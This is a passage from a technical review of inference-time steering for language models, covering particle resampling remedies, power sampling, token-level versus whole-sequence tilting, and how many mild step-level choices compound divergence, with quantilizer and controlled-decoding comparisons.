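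| Benchmark | 1.5B, standard | 1.5B, annealed | 7B, standard | 7B, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 93.8% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| MATH500 | 60.2% | 66.4% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| DeepMath | 22.7% | 25.0% | 34.4% | 35.9% |
| OmniMath | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.9% |

The largest gain is eight more problems solved out of 128, on MATH500 with the smaller model. With the larger model, the gains are only one or two problems. The pseudocode for the new filter also replaces multinomial resampling with a less random scheme, so annealing may not account for the whole difference.

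The case is stronger for AIME, where solutions are much longer, although each year's set has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025, with Qwen3-1.7B and population sizes from 2 to 32, average accuracy was 18.6% for the standard filter, 20.8% with annealing, and 23.0% with both annealing and look-ahead. In a separate test that allowed answers of up to 12,000 tokens, annealing raised accuracy from 26.6% to 38.9%. Best-of-n scored 28.8% in that test, so steering during generation had not helped the standard filter. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the annealed filter scored slightly lower than the standard one, 18.9% against 20.0%.

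According to the paper, the advantage is greatest for small populations. Its AIME results for the two Qwen2.5 models suggest the opposite, since in all four comparisons the gain was larger when the average gave more weight to large populations. With only two particles, there may be little diversity to preserve.

Annealing adds no model calls, but runs with 32 particles on AIME 2024 took 37% longer, probably because the surviving solutions were longer. Adding look-ahead brought the increase to 53%. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce the effect of an overconfident reward model but can't correct one that is consistently wrong. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) applies a similar safeguard but replaces the reward model with the language model's own entropy, which is a noisier score. Without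 the safeguard, one brief drop in entropy could make every particle copy a flawed solution.

### Which remedies keep the target?

A resampling rule preserves the target distribution if each particle's copies have, on average, the same total weight as the original particle. Multinomial resampling does this because it gives a particle with weight w an average of N·w copies, each with weight 1/N.

Entropic annealing doesn't preserve the target distribution, because the sampler chooses copies using the flattened weights and then weights them equally. To preserve the target, it would have to give each copy a weight proportional to the original weight divided by the flattened one. Look-ahead has the same problem, since the pseudocode never divides the look-ahead score back out. Even the standard filter doesn't sample from the whole-sequence tilt, because it multiplies the step scores together.

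**Resampling less often.** Waiting to resample until the effective sample size falls below a threshold preserves the target distribution, because the particles carry their weights forward. With N = 64 particles, Azizi and colleagues found that waiting longer led to fewer rounds of resampling, but each round removed more particles. Resampling at every check took 19.5 rounds per problem and left 22 distinct parents per round. A threshold of N/2 took 7 rounds and left 13 parents, while N/4 took 3.5 rounds and left 8. Accuracy on MATH500 was highest at N/2 and fell to 74.6% at N/4.

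**Raising the tilt gradually.** Power-SMC can also raise α gradually at the start without changing the final target. Raising α over the first 100 tokens increased the effective sample size at the first check from 14.5 to 27.5, and the number of distinct parents per round from 10 to 14. Raising it over 400 tokens increased these further, to 48 and 21, but accuracy was slightly lower than with 100 tokens. Azizi and colleagues suggest that a very slow start lets particles settle on poor approaches before the weights can separate them.

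Systematic resampling, a common alternative to multinomial resampling, picks parents at evenly spaced points, so each particle gets close to its expected number of copies. It still makes all the weights equal, and a light particle still usually disappears. It also isn't always better at preserving family lines. *Genealogical processes of sequential Monte Carlo methods and other non-neutral population models* (2024) finds edge cases where multinomial resampling merges fewer lines than the least random schemes.

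Chopthin, which Gandy and Lau published in 2016, lets the weights stay unequal within a limit. It calculates a threshold a from the current weights and treats particles according to their weight w:

- Below a: keep the particle with probability w/a, and raise its weight to a if it survives.
- From a up to ηa/2: leave the particle unchanged.
- From ηa/2 upwards: split the particle into copies that share its weight.

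*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) sets η, the largest allowed ratio between two weights after resampling, to about 5.8. With scores of 5 and 1.8 in the four-particle case, the weights differ by a factor of less than η/2, so chopthin changes nothing and both A's survive. With scores of 50 to 1, a forced round of chopthin keeps an A only about 20% of the time, compared with 8% for multinomial resampling, so gentler resampling gives little protection against a scorer that is very confident and wrong.

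Chopthin preserves the target distribution because a light particle of weight w survives with probability w/a and then carries weight a, so its expected weight is unchanged. In tests with 32 particles on three models and five benchmarks, it raised coverage (the share of problems for which at least one particle ends with a correct answer) in 13 of 15 cases.

Higher coverage didn't reliably improve the sampler's returned answer. When the sampler picked its answer at random by weight, chopthin did better than systematic resampling in seven cases, worse in six and the same in two, as expected from two methods that sample from the same target. A majority vote over distinct solutions made better use of the extra variety, and chopthin won nine cases, lost four and tied two. But the vote's result is no longer a sample from the target.

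**Keeping separate lineages.** In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi and colleagues add a minimum weight to chopthin. Before each possible resampling step, they raise any weight below 1/N of the largest weight to that level. In the 50-to-1 case, the minimum alone would cut the chance of losing both A's in a round of multinomial resampling from 0.92 to 0.41.

The results below are for GSM8K with 16 particles, each scored by the diffusion model's own confidence. Lineages are the starting particles that still have descendants at the end.

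| Resampling method | LLaDA-1.5 lineages | LLaDA-1.5 coverage | Dream-7B lineages | Dream-7B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 5.2 | 90.8% | 1.1 | 78.5% |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 92.9% | 1.1 | 77.3% |
| Chopthin with minimum weight | 10.0 | 94.2% | 4.4 | 89.9% |

Dream-7B's weights were so uneven that chopthin alone made almost no difference. The minimum weight changes the target because it raises some particles above their computed weights. With 16 particles, it can shift at most 48% of the total weight in one round, and the measured shifts were about a tenth of that. When an external reward model supplied the scores, the accuracy gains were small, and on MATH500 Dream-7B's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 48.2%.

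**Rewriting particles.** Metropolis-Hastings moves restore variety after resampling by proposing a new version of part of a particle. If the base model writes the new part, the sampler accepts it with probability

min(1, V̂(new)/V̂(old))

This keeps the population's current target unchanged. But if the score still wrongly favors B over A by 50 to 1, the move rejects 98% of proposed rewrites from B to A, so it has to use better evidence than the resampling used.

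Markovic-Voronov and colleagues get that evidence by generating two continuations of each version. They rewrite only the latest block of low-reward duplicates (512 tokens for maths problems), so they can't recover a branch that disappeared several blocks ago. As described earlier, their rewriting and weighting stages aim at different targets, so the combined method preserves neither target.

The comparison method used the same reward without rewriting or look-ahead, so the results don't show how much each contributed. On 82 programming tasks, where the reward came partly from running unit tests, the comparison method levelled off at 73% accuracy. The full method reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per task.

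All of these papers report accuracy on MATH500:

| Remedy | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Extra computation | Keeps the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling below N/2 instead of at every check | 75.2% | 76.2% | No extra model calls | Yes |
| Raising the tilt over 100 tokens | 74.0% | 76.2% | No extra model calls | Yes |
| Chopthin, answer picked by weight | 77.0% | 78.0% | No extra model calls | Yes |
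| Chopthin with minimum weight | 49.0% | 52.4% | No extra model calls | No |
| Rewriting with look-ahead | 71.0% | 79.0% | Rewrites and trial continuations | No |
| Entropic annealing | 60.2% | 66.4% | 37% more time on AIME 2024 | No |

We can't rank the remedies from these rows, because they differ in model, population size and how the final answer was chosen. Still, the remedies that keep the target distribution gained only 1 to 2 percentage points here, while those that change it gained 3 to 8. Some of the larger gains may come from targeting a distribution with more correct answers, rather than from sampling the original one more accurately.

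## Which unit of tilting works best in measured comparisons?

On maths and programming tests, whole-sequence tilts usually give more correct answers than token-level tilts of the same nominal strength. But token-level tilts get most of the improvement over the unsteered model with almost no extra computation, and in some tests they do better. Most direct comparisons use power sampling, which needs no external reward because it sharpens a model toward its own likely responses.

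### Power sampling against low temperature

Karan and Du sample approximately from the power distribution with a Metropolis-Hastings method:

1. Write the next block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything after it at the same temperature.
3. Accept the rewrite with a probability that depends on how well it fits the power distribution. Otherwise keep the old text.
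4. After ten attempted rewrites, move on to the next block.

Step 3 accepts the new text with probability min(1, R), where R is the product of the normalizing constants zₜ along the new text divided by the same product along the text it would replace. Low-temperature sampling divides by these constants, and the acceptance test corrects for this.

The experiments used α = 4 and counted one answer per problem. HumanEval has 164 programming problems with unit tests, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to train each model on maths problems.

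| Model and test | Unsteered | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
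| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling beat low temperature in all nine comparisons. On average, low temperature added 14 percentage points to the unsteered model and power sampling added another 6.6, so about two thirds of the total gain came from low temperature, the token-level tilt. Power sampling's widest margin over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence for power sampling because GRPO training had made that model worse.

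Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH500 answer. Two attempted rewrites per block improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points over none, and going from two to ten added at most about another 3 to 4 points. The rewrites also have to happen one after another. Azizi and colleagues timed the method on MATH500 and found that it took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling.

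### Do the cheaper samplers keep the gain?

Methods that tilt whole sequences scored higher than per-token tilting, according to the papers that introduced them. Power-SMC, the particle method from the previous two sections, scored 71.5% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for the Metropolis-Hastings method and 62.8% for low temperature, which tilts each token. It took only 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling. Across four models and four tests, it had the highest accuracy of any training-free method in 13 of 16 cases.

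Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, estimate the factor that low temperature leaves out, which depends on how concentrated a token's possible futures are. For each of eight likely candidate tokens, they sample eight continuations and average the continuations' probabilities raised to the power α − 1. Dividing these estimates by one another introduces a bias, so they add a statistical correction, without which accuracy fell by about 4.3% on average. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler scored 75.8% on MATH500 and took 0.22 minutes per problem, against 2.5 minutes for Metropolis-Hastings. It also beat low temperature with a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these papers, scoring 74.8% on MATH500 against 68.2%.

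Whole-sequence sharpening has a clearer advantage on models that reinforcement learning has already sharpened. Ji and colleagues found that low temperature reduced DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.2% to 41.2%, while their sampler raised it slightly, to 50.2%. Azizi and colleagues found that low temperature lowered the HumanEval score of Qwen3-4B, a model tuned for reasoning, from 46.8% to 40.8%, while Power-SMC raised it to 50.6%.

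Scores from different papers aren't comparable. Karan and Du report that unsteered Qwen2.5-7B solves 32.9% of HumanEval, while Azizi and colleagues report 64.0%. That difference is bigger than most of the gains from steering. The prompts and the rules for extracting answers probably differ.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu avoided this problem by running all the samplers on the same five models, using their own implementations of Power-SMC and Scalable Power Sampling. They also tested entropy-cut, a new version of the Metropolis-Hastings method that is more likely to cut a solution where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. Random cuts usually change details but not the overall approach, because most positions in a solution are in the middle of a calculation. A language model labelled a sample of the cuts on MATH500 and placed 19.6% of the entropy-based cuts at a real decision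 point, compared with 5.6% of the random ones.

These are the scores averaged over the five models:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.6% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 2.8% |
| Low temperature | 63.9% | 64.3% | 33.0% | 5.4% |
| Metropolis-Hastings, random cuts | 67.6% | 67.0% | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Power-SMC | 69.2% | 65.7% | 32.4% | 7.9% |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 68.7% | 64.9% | 32.4% | 7.9% |
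| Metropolis-Hastings, entropy cuts | 69.9% | 68.4% | 34.1% | 8.9% |

The samplers that need less compute keep the gain on maths but barely beat low temperature on HumanEval. On GPQA, the three older power samplers did worse than low temperature in 11 of 15 comparisons, so the improvements reported in the original papers mostly disappeared. Entropy-cut sampling beat low temperature in all 20 comparisons, though only by about one point on GPQA. Its advantage over random cuts is less certain, since it was statistically significant in only two of the six cases that the paper tested.

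The speed advantage also disappeared. In this comparison, Power-SMC and both Metropolis-Hastings methods took about the same time, and Scalable Power Sampling took nearly twice as long. One likely reason is that Power-SMC generates 64 tokens for every token it returns, whereas the Metropolis-Hastings method generates about nine. Generating in parallel is fast when the hardware would otherwise be idle. Azizi and colleagues timed their runs without specialized inference software, while Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu used software that keeps the hardware busier. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's versions of the other two samplers may also have been slower than the originals.

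Part of the gain from entropy-cut sampling comes from using more computation on each problem. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu gave best-of-n the same number of tokens as entropy-cut sampling and had it return the response with the highest average log-probability per token. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a single low-temperature answer was right 69.5% of the time, best-of-n 75.7% and entropy-cut sampling 78.8%. Matching the computation therefore reduced entropy-cut sampling's advantage from 9.3 points to 3.1.

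### Tests where the token-level version does as well or better

Gareev and colleagues compared local and global versions of top-k and top-p pruning on open-ended text. They tested four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and eight settings of each pruning rule. Their main measure was MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. In most configurations, the local version scored higher, and its texts were longer and less repetitive.

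One likely reason is that global pruning favours short texts, because it never restores the probability that long texts lose at each token.

The experiment probably understates the difference between the two versions. To produce each global sample, the method drew 500 texts from the local version and selected one using Metropolis-Hastings. Choosing among 500 draws can make any text at most 500 times more likely, which limits the divergence from the local version to log 500, or 6.2 nats. The true global distribution may be much further away, and even this partial move toward it made the text worse.

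A second test comes from Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, a method for predicting what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. It starts from several copies of a base model, each trained on a different reward, and combines them with weights wₖ:

π(y) ∝ p(y) · (π₁(y)/p(y))^w₁ · (π₂(y)/p(y))^w₂ · …

If every copy is the exact tilt for its own reward, this product is the exact whole-sequence tilt for the weighted sum of the rewards. In practice, PoEM applies the formula to each next token and renormalizes, so it samples from the token-level version.

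To measure how much this matters, Hamidieh and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 16 prompts and weighted each response by the product of its normalizing constants, which turns the token-level samples into samples from the whole-sequence product. They tested combinations of two, four and eight rewards, each at two strengths, and compared the token-level and whole-sequence versions with a model trained directly on the combined reward. In the last two columns, 0 means identical to the trained model and 1 means as far from it as the base model is.

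| Rewards combined | Strength | KL between versions (nats) | Change in reward | Distance, token-level | Distance, whole-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

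Reweighting barely changed the reward, which the table gives in standardized units. It moved the samples further from the trained model in all six settings, and the increase in distance was statistically significant in five. The two versions differ by up to 2.72 nats over 96 tokens, but that difference is almost unrelated to the reward.

The choice of rewards may explain part of this. They were simple text statistics such as average word length, vocabulary diversity and noun density, and several are averages over words, which is close to the case where token-level and whole-sequence tilts agree. A reward for a correct final answer would be a harder test. The trained models also weren't exact tilts, since each had only 28 training steps. The whole-sequence product therefore wasn't guaranteed to match the model trained on the combined reward. The estimate in the last row is noisy because the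 weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 11% of the responses.

### Blocks

Blocks are a compromise between tokens and whole responses. In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues used the same kind of trained scorer to tilt each token and to pick the best of several candidate blocks. In dialogue, picking blocks gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than tilting tokens, and came close to best-of-n on whole responses. The blockwise version also replaced the tilt with best-of-n, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit.

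Later evidence doesn't point to one best block length. In the bracket experiment by Rohatgi and colleagues, best-of-8 on each token gave more correct completions than best-of-32 on blocks of eight tokens, but far fewer distinct ones. Zenn and Geiping ran Scalable Power Sampling with blocks of 96, 192 and 384 tokens and found no consistent effect on accuracy across models and tests.

### When are likely answers right?

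These results disagree partly because matching a target distribution and producing good answers are different aims. Even a perfect sampler for a whole-sequence tilt improves answers only to the extent that the reward defining the tilt favors good ones. In power sampling, the reward is the log-probability of the response, so the method helps only where likely responses tend to be correct.

The earlier example with two first tokens shows how much the choice of unit can affect accuracy. The power distribution, which tilts whole sequences, nearly always picked *a*, which had one certain continuation. Low temperature, which tilts each token, nearly always picked *b*, which had 20. If *a* leads to the right answer, the power distribution is almost always right and low temperature almost always wrong. The results are reversed if *b* leads to the right answer, which the model can word in 20 ways.

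Zenn and Geiping give an exact condition. For responses to one prompt drawn from the power distribution,

rate of change of accuracy as α rises = covariance of correctness and log p(y)

Sharpening a little further therefore improves accuracy on a prompt only if its correct responses are, on average, more likely than its incorrect ones. Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH500 was roughly stable once α exceeded 2. If their sampler was accurate, then beyond that point the probability of a response to a given prompt was, on average across the test, almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Ji and colleagues saw lower accuracy at α = 8 than at 4 or 5, which suggests that the relation had turned negative.

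Zenn and Geiping measured the relation directly by running eight decoding methods on six benchmarks with at least a dozen models. Across the problems in a benchmark, answers with higher likelihood were usually correct more often. The link was strongest on MATH500 and weaker on GPQA and HumanEval. For base models it was negative on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

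However, a sampler can't use this pattern, because it chooses among answers to one problem. Easy problems tend to get answers that are both likely and correct, and hard problems answers that are neither. This produces a correlation across problems even if likelier answers to the same problem are no more often correct. Among responses to the same prompt, Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relation between probability and correctness, although the relation was stronger where the model was already accurate. Changing a method's settings almost always produced likelier text, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Switching to a method that produced likelier text didn't reliably improve accuracy either.

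Selecting for probability too aggressively can undo earlier gains. In tests by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, a single low-temperature answer from Qwen3-8B was right 77.6% of the time on MATH500. Generating several such answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability lowered accuracy to 74.4%.

Majority voting counts all the responses that reach the same result together, so it doesn't penalize an answer for having many possible wordings. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, a vote over 16 ordinary samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH500, ahead of both power samplers in that comparison and slightly ahead of GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0%, below both power samplers. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as final numbers, so it doesn't work for essays.

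## How much optimization do many mild choices add up to?

Many mild choices can add up to very strong optimization. Each step's divergence from the base model adds to the total, and the probability ratios multiply. A rule that looks mild at every step can therefore produce whole outputs that the base model would almost never write. How much harm this can do depends mainly on whether the steps all push in the same direction.

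### Divergence adds up

Let q be any steered distribution over responses, and p the base model. Both give a response a probability that is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

log(q(y)/p(y)) = log(q(y₁)/p(y₁)) + log(q(y₂ | y₁)/p(y₂ | y₁)) + …

Averaging both sides over responses drawn from q gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = E[d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ]

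Here dₜ is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after the first t − 1 tokens, averaged over prefixes sampled from q. The same rule applies to steps and blocks.

In the A/B example, the token-level tilt doesn't change the first token's distribution, and it moves the second token's by 0.37 nats after A and 0.51 after B. Each prefix occurs half the time, so the total is 0.44 nats. The whole-sequence tilt moves the first token's distribution by 0.115 nats and the second's by an average of 0.406, for a total of 0.52.

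dₜ is never negative, so a later step can't cancel the divergence of an earlier one. A shift of 0.01 nats is enough to make a fair coin land heads 57% of the time, and a thousand shifts of that size add up to 10 nats.

### A hundred coin flips

Suppose the output is a sequence of 100 fair coin flips, scored by the number of heads. Best-of-2 at each flip means tossing the coin twice and keeping a head if there is one. This raises the probability of heads to 75%, so sequences average 75 heads instead of 50. The KL divergence from fair flips is 0.131 nats per flip, or 13.1 nats for the whole sequence.

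This takes 200 tosses. Best-of-2 on whole sequences also takes 200 tosses, but it averages only 52.8 heads. To get 75 heads by drawing complete sequences until one has enough, we would need 3.5 million sequences on average. The difference grows quickly with length:

| Flips in the sequence | Tosses with best-of-2 at each flip | Divergence (nats) | Whole sequences drawn before one is at least three-quarters heads |
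|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 2.6 | 48 |
| 100 | 200 | 13.1 | 3.5 million |
| 200 | 400 | 26.2 | 2.4 trillion |

The methods also differ in how often their output beats a fresh draw from the base model. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n on whole responses does so at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting ties as half a win, so best-of-2 wins at most two times in three. Applying best-of-2 at each flip instead produces more heads than a fresh sequence over 99.9% of the time.

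Token-level and whole-sequence tilts agree here because the flips are independent and the score is a sum. Best-of-2 at each flip gives exactly the whole-sequence tilt in which every head multiplies a sequence's weight by 3. No other distribution that averages 75 heads is closer to the base model. Even so, a hundred of these mild tilts add up to an extreme one.

### Blockwise best-of-n

Language models usually apply this kind of selection to blocks. The method draws n candidates for the next block of B tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and goes on from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that

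KL(blockwise best-of-n‖p) ≤ (average number of blocks) × (log n − (n − 1)/n)

The second factor is the limit for a single best-of-n choice. The proof splits off the first block, applies that limit to it, and repeats the argument for the rest of the response. The proof works for any way of scoring partial text, however bad.

For a response of 1,024 tokens with n = 4, the bound gives:

| Block length | Blocks | Limit on divergence (nats) | Effective n |
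|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 2.5 | 34 |
| 64 | 16 | 10.2 | 72,000 |
| 16 | 64 | 40.7 | about 10¹⁸ |
| 1 | 1,024 | 652 | about 10²⁸³ |

In every row, the model generates 4,096 tokens. The effective n is the number of whole responses for which the best-of-n formula gives the same divergence. This number grows exponentially with the number of blocks because, as Beirami and colleagues explain, choosing block by block implicitly compares an exponentially large number of complete responses. Four candidates for each of 16 blocks could combine in about 4 billion ways if the blocks were independent. Those combinations share most of their text, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent draws.

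These are upper limits, and the lower rows probably overstate the real divergence by a lot. In the coin example, the theorem's limit is 19.3 nats but the true figure is 13.1, because the two tosses often agree. The overstatement is worse for language models, because the next token is often nearly certain. If one token has probability 99% and another 1%, best-of-4 produces a divergence of at most 0.025 nats, compared with the theorem's limit of 0.64. The limit is closer to the truth for long blocks, because samples of a long block are rarely identical.

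### Why whole-response selection falls behind

The coin result is an instance of the additive model described earlier, with m independent symbols, each scored between 0 and 1, and a reward that averages the scores. Long sequences nearly all have rewards close to the mean μ, so whole-sequence selection has little variation to work with. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a standard inequality to show that the chance of any of n sequences beating the mean by ε is at most

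1 − (1 − exp(−2mε²))ⁿ

This stays small until n is roughly exp(2mε²). For 100 flips and a gain of 0.25, that is about 270,000 sequences, and for 1,000 flips it is about 10⁵⁴.

Selecting each symbol separately avoids this. If every score is 0 or 1, best-of-n raises the average from μ to 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, so a gain of ε needs

n ≥ log(1 − μ − ε)/log(1 − μ)

The length m doesn't appear. For fair coins and a gain of 0.25, the answer is exactly 2.

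The paper also bounds how many samples soft best-of-n needs to approximate the tilted distribution over whole blocks, but the bound mistakenly uses cᵐ, where c is the relative variance of one symbol's weight. The relative variance of a product of m independent weights is (1 + c)ᵐ − 1. With the coin weights of 1 and 3, c is 0.25, so the printed formula implies that a single draw would almost perfectly match the tilt, when a single draw is just the base model, 13.1 nats away. With the correct expression, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes about 47 billion whole sequences, or about 250 draws at each flip. The paper's conclusion that whole blocks need exponentially more samples still holds.

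Selecting each symbol also takes extra compute, because the scorer has to run at every symbol. The paper suggests selecting reasoning steps as a practical middle ground, with a process reward model scoring each one.

Many small choices add up to a large gain only when the reward depends on many of them. In real text, unlike in this model, the reward may depend on only a few. For example, if the first line of a solution settles whether the answer is right, selecting among later lines adds divergence but no accuracy.

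### Quantilizers in repeated choices

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Over T choices these factors multiply, so a sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. Picking from the top tenth at each of ten steps can raise a sequence's probability by a factor of 10¹⁰, while picking once from the top tenth of complete ten-step sequences can raise it by a factor of only 10.

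For example, suppose a human trader has a one in ten chance of making an unusually large sale each day, independently of other days, and ten large sales in a row would crash the market. In any ten-day period, the trader has a one in 10 billion chance of causing a crash. If large sales score best, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions each day makes a large sale every day and always causes the crash. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of ten-day plans has at most a one in a billion chance of causing it.

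No guarantee can be tighter than these factors without some knowledge of the hidden cost. *When to use quantilization* argues that an adversary could put all the cost on whichever action the steering made more likely, and the guarantee has to cover that case.

According to MIRI's announcement, Jessica Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is unsurprising, because quantilizing each choice loses the overall guarantee, as in the trading example, and quantilizing over complete runs keeps the guarantee but gives up most of the benefit. In the coin example, the top tenth of 100-flip sequences averages 58.8% heads, but the top tenth of 10,000-flip sequences averages only 50.9%.

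A designer could instead keep the total factor at 10 by choosing less selectively at each step:

| Choices | Factor if each picks from the top 10% | Top fraction per choice that keeps the total factor at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 79.4% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 99.8% |

With a thousand choices, the quantilizer can do little more than avoid the very worst actions.

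The compounding disappears if each choice has a separate cost and doesn't affect later choices. Each expected cost then grows by at most a factor of 1/q, so the total does too, however many choices there are. The market crash doesn't meet this condition because its cost depends on the combination of sales.

Quantilal control, an extension of quantilizers to sequences of decisions, replaces this condition with a weaker one. It allows actions to affect what happens later, but it assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, one for each state the agent passes through, with later penalties discounted in the same way as rewards. The worst case then depends on a single number, the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the reference policy visit any state, with later visits discounted too. The method maximizes

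expected reward − η × (largest visit ratio)

where η sets how much weight to give the hidden cost. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the ratio is 10, the new policy spends at most 10% of its time there. The ratio compares visits over the whole run, so it doesn't multiply from step to step.

The guarantee assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the designer knows how each action changes the state and how often the reference policy visits each state. The penalty must also depend only on the current state, so in the trading example the guarantee covers the crash only if the state records how many large sales have come in a row. The reference policy then almost never reaches a count of ten, so a policy with a small visit ratio almost never does either. Under these assumptions a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the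 main obstacle is describing a real environment this way.

### Does a large divergence mean danger?

A large divergence can make a harmful outcome likely, but it doesn't have to. A divergence of 13.1 nats is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 96% if the whole shift goes toward that event. A different shift of the same size can leave the event's probability unchanged or lower it.

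Suppose best-of-2 prefers heads on odd-numbered flips and tails on even-numbered ones. Each flip still moves 0.131 nats from the base model, and the total over 100 flips is still 13.1 nats. The base model would rarely produce the resulting pattern of mostly heads on odd flips and mostly tails on even ones. But the average number of heads stays at 50, and getting 75 or more heads becomes less likely than under the base model, because the number of heads varies less.

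Steps tilted toward unrelated scores fall in between. If a separate random draw decides which way each flip is tilted, the tilts mostly cancel, and the average number of heads typically shifts by about 2.5 instead of 25. The shift then grows with the square root of the number of steps, rather than in proportion to it as it does when every step is tilted the same way.

The worrying case is therefore a scorer that makes the same mistake at every step. Its bias pushes every step in the same direction, as a shared goal would, even if nobody intended it. For instance, a process reward model that slightly overrates confident wording would favour it in every line of a long solution. Testing steps one at a time might not reveal this, since each choice would look like something the base model would ordinarily write.

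In this example, step-level and sequence-level optimization perform about the same under an equal limit on total divergence for the whole run. Best-of-16 on complete sequences of 100 flips diverges by 1.84 nats and gets about 58.8 heads. Spreading 1.84 nats evenly over the flips gives nearly 60. Most of the apparent power of step-level selection here therefore comes from its larger total divergence.

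But a fixed budget leaves less for each choice as runs get longer. A budget of 1.84 nats spread over 10,000 flips raises the share of heads only to about 51%. A developer who wants a noticeable improvement at every step of a long run has to accept a total divergence that grows with the length of the run.

### Does quality fall as step-level search gets stronger?

Compounding doesn't by itself make true quality fall. Suppose a scorer rates each candidate step as its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Half of the score gained by best-of-n is then true quality and half is error. With best-of-2 over 100 steps, total true quality rises by 40 standard deviations of one step's quality, and the scorer overestimates the total by the same amount. The overestimate grows with the number of steps, but more selection always raises true quality.

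Quality can fall if the scorer occasionally makes errors much larger than the real differences between steps, or if the features it overrates do damage. Selecting among whole responses lowered accuracy in the GSM8K test described earlier, even though best-of-512 diverges from the original model by at most 5.24 nats. If divergence alone caused the drop, selecting at every block should do much worse.

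Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence against that. Their method, RMOD, steers a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by drawing 16 candidates for each block of 16 tokens. Trained networks predict the final helpfulness and harmlessness scores from each candidate, and RMOD picks the best block after giving more weight to whichever objective is doing worse. GPT-4o judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The win rate below compares each method's weaker quality with the unsteered model's.

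| Method | Win rate | KL from the unsteered model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | at most 27.7 |
| Model trained to copy RMOD's responses | 57.9% | 8.5 |
| Blockwise selection with equal weights | 57.6% | at most 28.1 |
| GRPO on both objectives | 54.6% | 336 |
| DPO on both objectives | 52.8% | 0.5 |

The first limit uses the theorem of Beirami and colleagues and an average of about 15 blocks per response, and it corresponds to an effective n of about 3 trillion. The judge still preferred the steered responses. GRPO moved the model at least 12 times as far, measured by divergence, but won less often. Divergence predicts quality poorly in this comparison, at least across different methods.

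RMOD's true divergence may be well below the upper bound of 27.7 nats. A model trained on RMOD's responses came within about one percentage point of its win rate with a divergence of only 8.5 nats. Either the bound is loose, or the trained model didn't reproduce changes that had no effect on the judge's decisions.

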